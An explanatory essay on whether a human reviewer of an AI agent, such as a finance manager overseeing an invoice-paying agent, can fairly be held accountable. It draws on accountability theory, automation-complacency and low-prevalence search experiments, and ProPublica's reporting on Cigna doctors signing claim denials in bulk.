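# Can a human in the loop stay accountable when AI workflows are unpredictable?

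## What it takes for a human reviewer to be accountable

A human in the loop is a person whose review, approval or takeover is part of an automated process. Organisations put people in this position mainly because they may catch the machine's mistakes and can answer for the result. The practice developed around processes whose steps someone had written down beforehand. An AI agent is an AI system that instead receives a goal, plans its own steps and acts through software tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. Its workflow, or sequence of steps, takes shape only as it runs, so the person overseeing it may not know at what points they will be involved, or even whether they will be. This makes it unclear whether that person can fairly answer for what the agent does.

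### One invoice process, run two ways

A company that pays several hundred supplier invoices a month might use conventional software that takes every invoice through the same five steps. The software reads the amount and the bank details, matches them against the purchase order, and confirms that the warehouse received the goods. At step 4, a finance manager sees the invoice, the order and the delivery note side by side and approves or rejects the invoice. Step 5 is the payment. The manager knows these steps in advance. She also knows that no money leaves without her approval, that the daily number of invoices is fairly steady, and that she will always be deciding whether the company owes this sum to this supplier.

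Suppose the company replaces the software with an AI agent. Its instructions are to pay all valid invoices on time and to ask the manager when it needs help. It can search the contracts, write to suppliers and send payments, and it pays most invoices without contacting her. On Tuesday it processes an invoice that is £400 higher than the order, finds a clause on fuel surcharges in the contract, and pays. At ten to five on Thursday, it messages her to say that a supplier has changed its bank account and that it has confirmed the change by email, and requests permission to proceed. The following week, it sends her a question about whether a disputed late fee falls under English or Irish law. She then hears nothing for nine days and cannot tell whether the agent is paying invoices correctly.

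Under the old software the manager could foresee four things:

- where in the process she would come in;
- when, and how often;
- what question she would have to answer;
- what information she would have in front of her.

A reviewer's role is foreseeable when she knows all four beforehand, but she can know some without the others. A rule that sends her every invoice above £10,000 fixes the place, the question and the documents, so only the number of invoices is unpredictable. The fourth, the documents she will see, is the easiest to overlook when it is missing. In the message about the bank account, the manager reads that the agent has confirmed the change, but she does not see which email address it wrote to. If a fraudster supplied that address, the confirmation is worthless.

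Some of this unpredictability is deliberate. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a shared service that passes agents' requests to people. They want specific events to trigger these requests, such as a large financial impact, low model confidence or an unfamiliar case, because continuous human involvement would cancel the efficiency gained by automating. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, also treats intervention as an exception, and advises organisations to replace or reconfigure a system if staff must intervene repeatedly. Yet in his own example of a stock system that reorders goods, a person must be able to review an order and change its quantity or timing before it goes out, which is close to the old invoice process.

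How much the manager can foresee therefore depends partly on how people choose to set up the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five roles for an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action. An observer can read a log and press an emergency off-switch. A developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent for any of these roles, including one where it consults the user before every action. The essay leaves open how an agent can reliably tell when to seek approval, since it would first have to determine which actions are consequential. By telling the invoice agent to ask "when it needs help", the company left its finance manager to deal with this unsolved problem.

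### Accountability, liability and presence

People use the word "accountability" for almost any good quality in an institution, including openness, fairness and efficiency. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, Mark Bovens defines it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor may be a person or an organisation. The forum may be a superior, an auditor, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is just supplying information, but he accepts informal ones such as damage to a reputation.

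The manager at step 4 easily fits this definition. If she lets a bad invoice through, the finance director can ask her why, she can point to the three documents, and the director can judge whether a careful person would have noticed. It is harder to say which conduct she would be explaining when she oversees the agent. She could explain her click on the changed bank account, but she has no conduct to explain for the fuel surcharge unless agreeing to oversee the agent counts.

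Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. A complete log of the agent's steps provides transparency, but accountability begins only when a particular forum examines the log and can judge someone on it. Control is broader because it includes orders and rules laid down in advance, while accountability concerns what an actor has already done. A company can therefore have many rules for its agent without anyone having to explain the outcome.

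Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider cannot tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, its most senior official, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach the most morally adequate because it is based on what each person actually contributed rather than their formal position. The title "approver" in a process diagram is a formal position, so it does not settle what the manager contributed to a payment.

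Liability is legal responsibility for harm, and it can fall on someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. If the agent pays a fraudster, the company may still owe the supplier the money, whoever approved the payment. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. It adds that holding people responsible when they lacked these is unfair, and that courts will struggle to enforce it.

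They are equally firm that a person can be "in the loop" without having control. The person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more, or may do nothing more than press a button when a light goes on. Meaningful review requires the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the outcome.

### Knowledge and control

Two conditions for holding someone responsible recur throughout this literature. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), writes that the person must know the particular facts surrounding the action, and must be able to decide freely and choose among suitable alternatives. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), calls these the epistemic condition and the control condition, their usual names in philosophy.

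An unforeseeable role makes it harder for the manager to have both the knowledge and the control she needs. She cannot prepare for a question she does not expect, and she may not be competent to answer it, since she trained as an accountant and knows nothing about late fees in Irish law. She knows only what the agent's message tells her about the case. She may also have little control over the outcome. The message may arrive when she has ten minutes left in the day or is on leave, and it may offer only "yes" and "no" when the right answer is to telephone the supplier. The agent may already have taken steps that she cannot undo, or it may never contact her, leaving her no decision to make.

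A reviewer whose role is unforeseeable can still satisfy the conditions. A doctor on duty in an emergency department does not know which patient will arrive next. The hospital trains her for the range of likely cases and gives her records, colleagues and the authority to act, and few people think it unfair to ask her afterwards what she did. The finance manager could be better placed to handle an unexpected question, if she gets the whole file and two days to answer, than to handle step 4, if that means checking three hundred invoices before lunch from a machine so seldom wrong that she has stopped looking closely (automation complacency). Foreseeability matters because it normally allows an organisation to supply the skill, information and time beforehand. If the organisation supplies them in some other way, the objection to holding the reviewer responsible weakens.

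Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz draw a stronger link between power and responsibility in a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar. They argue that to be effective, a person overseeing an AI system needs sufficient control over it, suitable access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. In their view, being effective is equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If they are right, a company cannot take away a reviewer's power to make a difference and still leave her responsible. Their condition about intentions also means that a reviewer can be responsible but ineffective, like a manager who has the file, the time and the authority but approves everything because she wants to go home.

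### The responsibility gap

Matthias's argument starts with the operating manual, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what a machine will do in normal use. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

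Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement, because nobody can write the manual for them. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for the growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to assume responsibility for. Society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

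Matthias had considered adding a human checker. For example, an expert could verify each diagnosis made by a program that identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy images, and take responsibility for it. But the program is meant for places that have no expert, and Matthias remarks that if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. In other cases, the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to be supervised, as with a controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

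That dismissal is too quick for the invoice process, because a manager who checks forty doubtful invoices out of four hundred saves most of the labour and may still prevent most of the losses. But selective review works only if the forty are the right ones, and when an agent selects them, nobody can predict which it will choose. Matthias's point applies even if the agent doesn't learn from one invoice to the next. Its maker cannot list the steps it will take or the occasions on which it will ask for help, so the manager has no instructions for her own job.

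Later writers have divided the problem that Matthias named into several. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which concerns people's readiness to prevent harm. The distinction is useful here because a company may still owe a supplier an explanation for a misdirected payment even if nobody deserves blame for it.

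### The moral crumple zone

When it is unclear who is responsible for a failure, people usually still hold someone responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human operator for an accident even though the operator had limited control over the automated system. The operator then shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

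One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. The design of the control room and a clogged filter that managers had ignored for weeks got far less attention.

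The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots, suddenly in control, raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angles, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It resumed each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct thing to do. Elish notes that under the certification rules, an autopilot is functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A problem caused by the handover itself can therefore only be counted as the pilot's failure.

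Elish accepts that these operators were partly to blame. The staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the pilots had enough information to recover. She objects that the operators received a disproportionate share of the blame, and she is concerned with public perceptions, mainly in the United States, more than with liability in court. Two famous accidents cannot establish how common the pattern is, and Elish supplies a counterexample. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame. Months of inquiry came before the publicity, and the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

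The finance manager is more exposed than those technicians. If the new bank account turns out to belong to a fraudster, the payment record will contain dozens of actions by the agent and one by a human, at ten to five.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask how a system must be designed for people to remain in control of it. They build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, under which a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the decision process to include machines, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

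The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. For example, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent that decides when to contact its reviewer can fail in the same way. Suppose the invoice agent asks for help whenever a document has an unusual layout. For months this may look like good judgement, because badly laid-out invoices are often suspicious. But if a fraudster sends a neat invoice, the agent won't ask for help, and the manager can't correct the failure because she only sees the cases the agent passes to her.

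The tracing condition requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. A person can be responsible because of an earlier choice, as with a drunk driver who was in no state to steer but who chose to drink. Responsibility can also fall on other people. On this account, a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he neglects the check and later finds himself locked in, he is responsible. If he did check, and the fault lay with engineers or inspectors he had to rely on, they are responsible instead. Designers must therefore build systems that users can check in this way.

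Neither condition requires a person at every step, and the reasons the system tracks can be those of someone other than its operator. An invoice agent that works unattended all night could satisfy both conditions. An agent that sends the manager forty approval requests a day could fail both if the requests concern the wrong things and nobody in the company understands why it sends them.

### Filling the gap

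Kiener denies that there is a responsibility gap. Designers, testers, regulators and users all contribute to what an AI system does, and he holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against it, even if she was not at fault. He gives the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but he still owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Several people can be answerable for the same harm. In another of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car speeds up during a brief break in the fog because of the way Carol wrote the software, and skids because Dan fitted tyres with less grip on wet roads. Neither cause would have been enough alone, but both people are answerable, and adding more contributors would not reduce each person's responsibility. Matthias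 has turned his attention to powerful companies, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

Kiener's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks nobody has to explain anything, but it helps less with the question of consequences. He deliberately asks little of an answerable person. An honest statement that they did their best may be enough, and proof of due care averts blame. Bovens's forum can also judge and punish, which brings back the earlier difficulty. Kiener thinks the real challenge is coping with so many answerable people, and Elish's cases suggest that a forum in a hurry may simply blame the nearest human operator. Not every overseer is answerable, either. In Kiener's discussion of backup systems, someone who merely stood ready while another cause did the damage is not answerable for it. By that reasoning, a manager whom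 the agent never contacted would have little to answer for, unless her failure to look counts as a cause.

A different reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance for what they cannot foresee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She cannot predict the result, but she is still responsible for it because she knowingly chose a random method. A finance manager who agrees to oversee an agent, knowing that it may contact her about anything or not at all, seems to be in a similar position.

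The finance manager's situation is only partly like the coin example. The person with the coin chose to use it and knew exactly what kind of uncertainty she was accepting. The manager may have been assigned the job and told by the supplier that the agent asks about anything important. The theory that the coin example illustrates requires people to have appropriate evidence when they take responsibility, and a sales presentation is poor evidence. Accepting responsibility in advance seems fair when the person knew how unreliable the calls might be, could refuse the role or change its terms, and had the means to do the job. These conditions fit the executive who chose to deploy the agent better than they fit the manager.

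### Six arrangements, from the most foreseeable role to the least

The same finance manager could be in any of six positions, which are ordered only by foreseeability. The time available for review doesn't follow that order, since a manager at a fixed checkpoint may have four seconds for each invoice and one who reviews payments afterwards may have a week.

1. **Fixed checkpoint.** Every invoice stops at step 4. She knows the place, the rhythm, the question and the documents.
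2. **Routing by a known rule.** Software sends her invoices above £10,000 and pays the rest. She knows the rule and the question, but not which invoices will meet it.
3. **Known role at an unknown moment.** The system may at any time hand her one specified task, such as taking over a payment run that has stalled. She can rehearse the task without knowing when it will come.
4. **Unknown question at an unknown moment.** The agent asks about a bank account on Thursday and about Irish law the week after. She can prepare only in general terms.
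5. **Review after the event.** At the end of the month she receives the finished payments and the agent's record of them. She knows the date, but not what the agent will have done by then, and she can repair a mistake but no longer prevent it.
6. **No call at all.** The agent pays, and she learns of it from the bank or from an angry supplier. Anything she has to answer for lies further back, in the permissions she gave the agent and the checks she made before it started.

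## Experiments on people watching predictable and unpredictable machines

Results are mixed on whether reviewers do better when their role is more foreseeable. Psychologists have tested parts of this question for decades, mostly with pilots, plant operators and baggage screeners in mind. In one well-known experiment, people caught more of a machine's failures when its performance was less consistent.

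### Steady and changeable automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people did three tasks in a flight simulator on a personal computer. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, and they kept the fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off. The third task was to watch a set of gauges and correct any fault. The computer did most of this, but it missed some faults, and the person had to catch those.

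*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred at unpredictable moments in each ten-minute block. In the constant group, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) in every block for the other half. In the variable group, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, so the person had to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key within ten seconds. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable.

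The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group caught significantly more of the failures in each of the next eleven. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes, leaving every fault to the participants. The constant group improved but still did not catch up with the variable group.

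The number of failures does not explain why the variable group did better. That group had to catch an average of four and a half per block. Half of the constant group had to catch seven, and they did no better than the half who had to catch two. The variable group also did not neglect the joystick or the fuel.

The researchers had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form an opinion of a device when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter strengthens that opinion. Someone who sees the same performance block after block makes up their mind about the machine and checks it less. Later work fits this explanation. People revise their estimate of a machine's reliability when it surprises them, and they revise it faster when its behaviour is changeable, although individuals vary a great deal.

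Parasuraman and colleagues found that when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency seems to need other work that competes for attention, which a finance manager has. Contrary to the 1992 report, later experiments found that people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable overall, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

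### Learning where a machine goes wrong

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game for online workers to study failures that, unlike the simulator's faults, had a pattern people could discover. Objects pass along an assembly line, and an AI adviser called Marvin recommends whether to class each one as defective. The worker can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing. If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Workers cannot judge the objects themselves, so they can earn a high score only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

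In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and then realised that colour was irrelevant. Workers scored lower when the rule for Marvin's errors had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, and generally when the objects had more features.

Adding chance to the errors made the rule harder to learn. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the rule, even if not on all of them, the share of workers who made the best choice rose with practice and reached 100%. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the others, the share stayed close to 50%. Knowing the rule was still useful in that version because, by the formula above, accepting Marvin's advice lost 13 cents on average on objects that fitted the rule and gained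 1 cent on the others.

The game was easier than most oversight jobs in one respect, because the workers found out after every object whether they had chosen well. A manager who approves a payment to a fraudster may not find out for weeks. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, and may have excluded some people who tried to learn but failed.

A person who knows the pattern of an AI's failures can sometimes prevent them as well as catch them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, a 2021 paper on explainable AI, describes a battle game in which the researchers had made the AI fail in particular situations. In one example, the AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to lure the enemy elsewhere.

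Such knowledge goes out of date when the machine changes. Bansal and colleagues report that an update can make a model more accurate but reduce the combined accuracy of the person and the model, if the new version errs where the user had learned to trust the old one. The same group argues in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. If the invoice agent gets a new model, the finance manager could have to learn again when to trust it, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

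These findings are compatible with those from the flight simulator. The pilots had to keep looking at the gauges, and changes in reliability seem to have helped them do so. Marvin's users had to deal with every object anyway, but they needed to know which recommendations to distrust. A consistent pattern of errors helps people judge recommendations, though consistent performance can make it harder for them to keep monitoring.

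### Rare signals and missed targets

Vigilance research studies how well people sustain attention. In a typical experiment, someone watches a display for brief, infrequent signals that come at irregular times. People generally detect simple signals better when the intervals are regular, because they can anticipate the next one. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites vigilance studies as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

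A manager can look at an invoice for as long as she needs, unlike someone watching for a flicker on a screen. Even with that advantage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the proportion of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

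Professionals also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half the cases they saw had cancer. The miss rate was 30% in the normal work and 12% for the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a summary of the study.

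The effect can be even larger for individual kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. For comparison, one fraudulent invoice among four hundred is a rate of 0.25%.

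Some researchers suspected that people were pressing the "no target" key out of habit, and found that people corrected many of their misses when given the chance. But according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, letting people correct their responses made only a marginal difference in later experiments with difficult searches. People also appear to stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and to want stronger evidence before they call something a target.

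This is a problem for the fixed checkpoint, the most foreseeable of the six arrangements. If software removes most bad invoices before step 4, the manager knows exactly what she has to do but almost never finds anything wrong. As the software improves, fewer bad invoices reach her, and she becomes more likely to miss each one.

### Planted test items

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for this effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

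Airports use a similar method. Their X-ray machines sometimes project a stored image of a gun or bomb onto a real passenger's bag, and tell the screener immediately afterwards if she has detected a planted image. The system raises the number of threats that screeners see and also measures their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who detect too few planted images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

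Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted items in the laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L-like shapes. Only 10% of the 250 real trials contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either in one burst or scattered among the others, helped the students find more of the real targets without significantly increasing false alarms.

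In a later experiment with two kinds of target, T and O, the more often a letter appeared in the planted trials, the better the students became at finding it, but the benefit did not spread much to the other letter. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the students' eyes went more readily to shapes that resembled the planted target, though they did not inspect more items. Becker and colleagues also concluded that planted trials work by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone. Telling reviewers that fraud is common may not have the same effect, since *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from experience and from instructions affect searches differently.

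Planted items also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners at a European airport to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This share was 8% for threats projected onto bags and 65% for threats projected onto loose items in trays. Screeners at this airport detected 88% of planted images, but this may overstate how often they catch real weapons, because some may have learned to recognise the fakes. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners.

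An organisation could plant false invoices or, for the person approving a coding agent's actions, a dangerous command. This works better at a fixed checkpoint than with an agent that may ask about anything, because the organisation has to know what a failure looks like before it can plant one. Becker's results also suggest that practice with altered bank details would do little to help the manager notice a misread contract.

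### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in 1983 why automation can make the work left to people harder. Her examples came from process plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to any job in which a person watches a machine and takes over when it fails.

"Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. But the designer's own mistakes can be a major source of trouble when the plant is running. The designer also leaves the operator any tasks that the designer can't work out how to automate, so the operator is responsible for an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support.

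Operators need skill to take over a process, and that skill fades without practice. This worry has returned with AI agents. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while one who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot and then struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged. Taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for it. An operator who must act at once has to decide with very little information.

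Nobody can stay attentive to a display on which almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it, but then someone must notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. The operator also cannot verify each of the machine's decisions in real time, because the company installed the machine to make them better or faster than a person can. He can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable, and Bainbridge asks whose judgement should prevail if the company automated the task because human judgement was inadequate.

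Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. Simulators help with faults that trainers can foresee, but for other faults trainers can teach only general strategies. Companies train operators to follow written procedures, but these cannot cover every case, so the companies also depend on operators to think for themselves when no procedure applies.

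She recommends that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. But she advises against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, an idea the flight simulator results might suggest, because the operators would stop trusting it. In one study she cites, people who distrusted the computer made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking it just gave them more work.

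### Newer experiments

Recent experiments largely support the older finding that people rely too much on automated help. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested people in simulated air traffic control, with a basic aid that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and a more advanced aid that automated more of the task. People were worse at noticing a failure of the advanced aid when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they were relying on the highlighting to decide where to look. An invoice agent that both makes payments and flags suspicious ones carries a similar risk, since one misunderstanding could cause it to make a bad payment and fail to flag it.

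*From Use to Oversight* reports an experiment in which 48 people were given different descriptions of an AI writing assistant and used it to write a cover letter. The assistant occasionally suggested something ungrammatical. The people whose description gave them a better understanding of the system found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. This suggests that an explanation can increase trust without improving checking. The result is consistent with the Marvin experiments, because knowing how a system works is different from knowing when it errs.

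Neither experiment involved an agent that plans a long task and decides when to consult someone. They also don't show how well people notice a gradual decline in reliability. Tan et al. describe automation that becomes less reliable without any explicit sign, so its operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while doing their own work.

### How often, in what pattern and when

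People disagree about whether predictability helps partly because they use the word for three things: how often a machine fails, whether its failures follow a pattern, and whether the person watching knows when they will have to step in. The evidence on how often machines fail is the most extensive. People tend to miss rare failures and targets, and a steady failure rate can reduce their attention even when failures are common.

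There is less evidence about patterns of AI errors. The Marvin experiments show that people can learn a simple, dependable pattern, but *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) says that little earlier research had compared different patterns.

Knowing when the machine will need attention is the least tested of the three, at least outside simple vigilance tasks. In the flight simulator, faults came at unpredictable moments for both groups, so the variable group's success does not show that unexpected calls help people. Marvin's users and the baggage screeners dealt with every item in turn and never had to wait for a call.

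In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to the computer for ten, and then take it back, four times over. People performed about as well after taking the task back as before handing it over. But the handovers followed a fixed schedule for everyone who had automation. Without a group that had to take the task back at random moments, the experiment cannot show whether knowing the schedule helped.

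## Doctors signing off insurance denials at Cigna: a fixed checkpoint

Many American states require a doctor to make the decision when a health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment on medical grounds. Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to do this. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, medical directors handled some of these refusals at a fixed checkpoint, where they knew in advance at what stage cases would reach them, what they had to decide and what information they would have. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors signed these refusals in bulk without opening the patients' files.

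### How PxDx worked

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It starts after the patient has had the treatment:

1. The patient's doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software looks up the procedure on a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
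4. If they do not match, the software marks the claim for denial and passes it to a medical director in a batch with others.
5. The medical director signs the batch electronically, and each patient receives a letter refusing payment.

One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica about signing off denials: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

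One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid more than seven months after the test.

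Cigna had a financial reason for not opening files. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For cheap tests, it cost less to pay the bill. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then, it had paid for every such test without review. It estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. An ordinary review of each denial would probably have cost more than that, so the saving depended on the doctor doing almost nothing.

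### Three thousand cases an hour

According to documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, one doctor could sign 3,000 denials an hour and all 300,000 in 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks.

For comparison, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) found in *Cigna Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* that Cigna's internal spreadsheets for early 2022 listed four minutes for a different task, prior authorisation, which means deciding whether to cover a treatment before the patient has it. At that rate, 300,000 cases would take 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 60 doctors.

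| Time per case | Cases per hour | Hours for 300,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds (PxDx average) | 3,000 | 100 |
| 30 seconds (a supposed glance at the file) | 120 | 2,500 |
| 4 minutes (prior authorisation) | 15 | 20,000 |

Prior authorisation often concerns expensive drugs or surgery, so four minutes may be too long for a vitamin D test. The middle row is therefore based on a doctor needing only half a minute to open a file and glance at it. Even that is 25 times the PxDx average.

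An average of 1.2 seconds per case leaves time for few careful reviews, even if the rest were quick. If a doctor spent two minutes on one case in every hundred, that case would use all the time the average allows for the hundred, leaving none for the other ninety-nine.

A few doctors also did much of the work. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in the two months, and two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. The 121,000 denials took about 40 hours at the average pace, but would have taken about four years of full-time work at four minutes each. By comparison, ProPublica reported elsewhere on court testimony, in a case involving the insurer Aetna, that a medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year. That allows about twelve minutes for each.

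### Cigna's reply

Cigna disputes this account. In *Cigna Healthcare Affirms its Approach to Expediting Physician Payments*, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for about 50 relatively cheap tests and treatments. It said the software matches codes and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In an undated rebuttal, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna said it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims. It also said that nobody loses care, because the treatment has already happened, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. According to Cigna, most patients pay nothing extra because providers in its network should not bill them for the denied amount.

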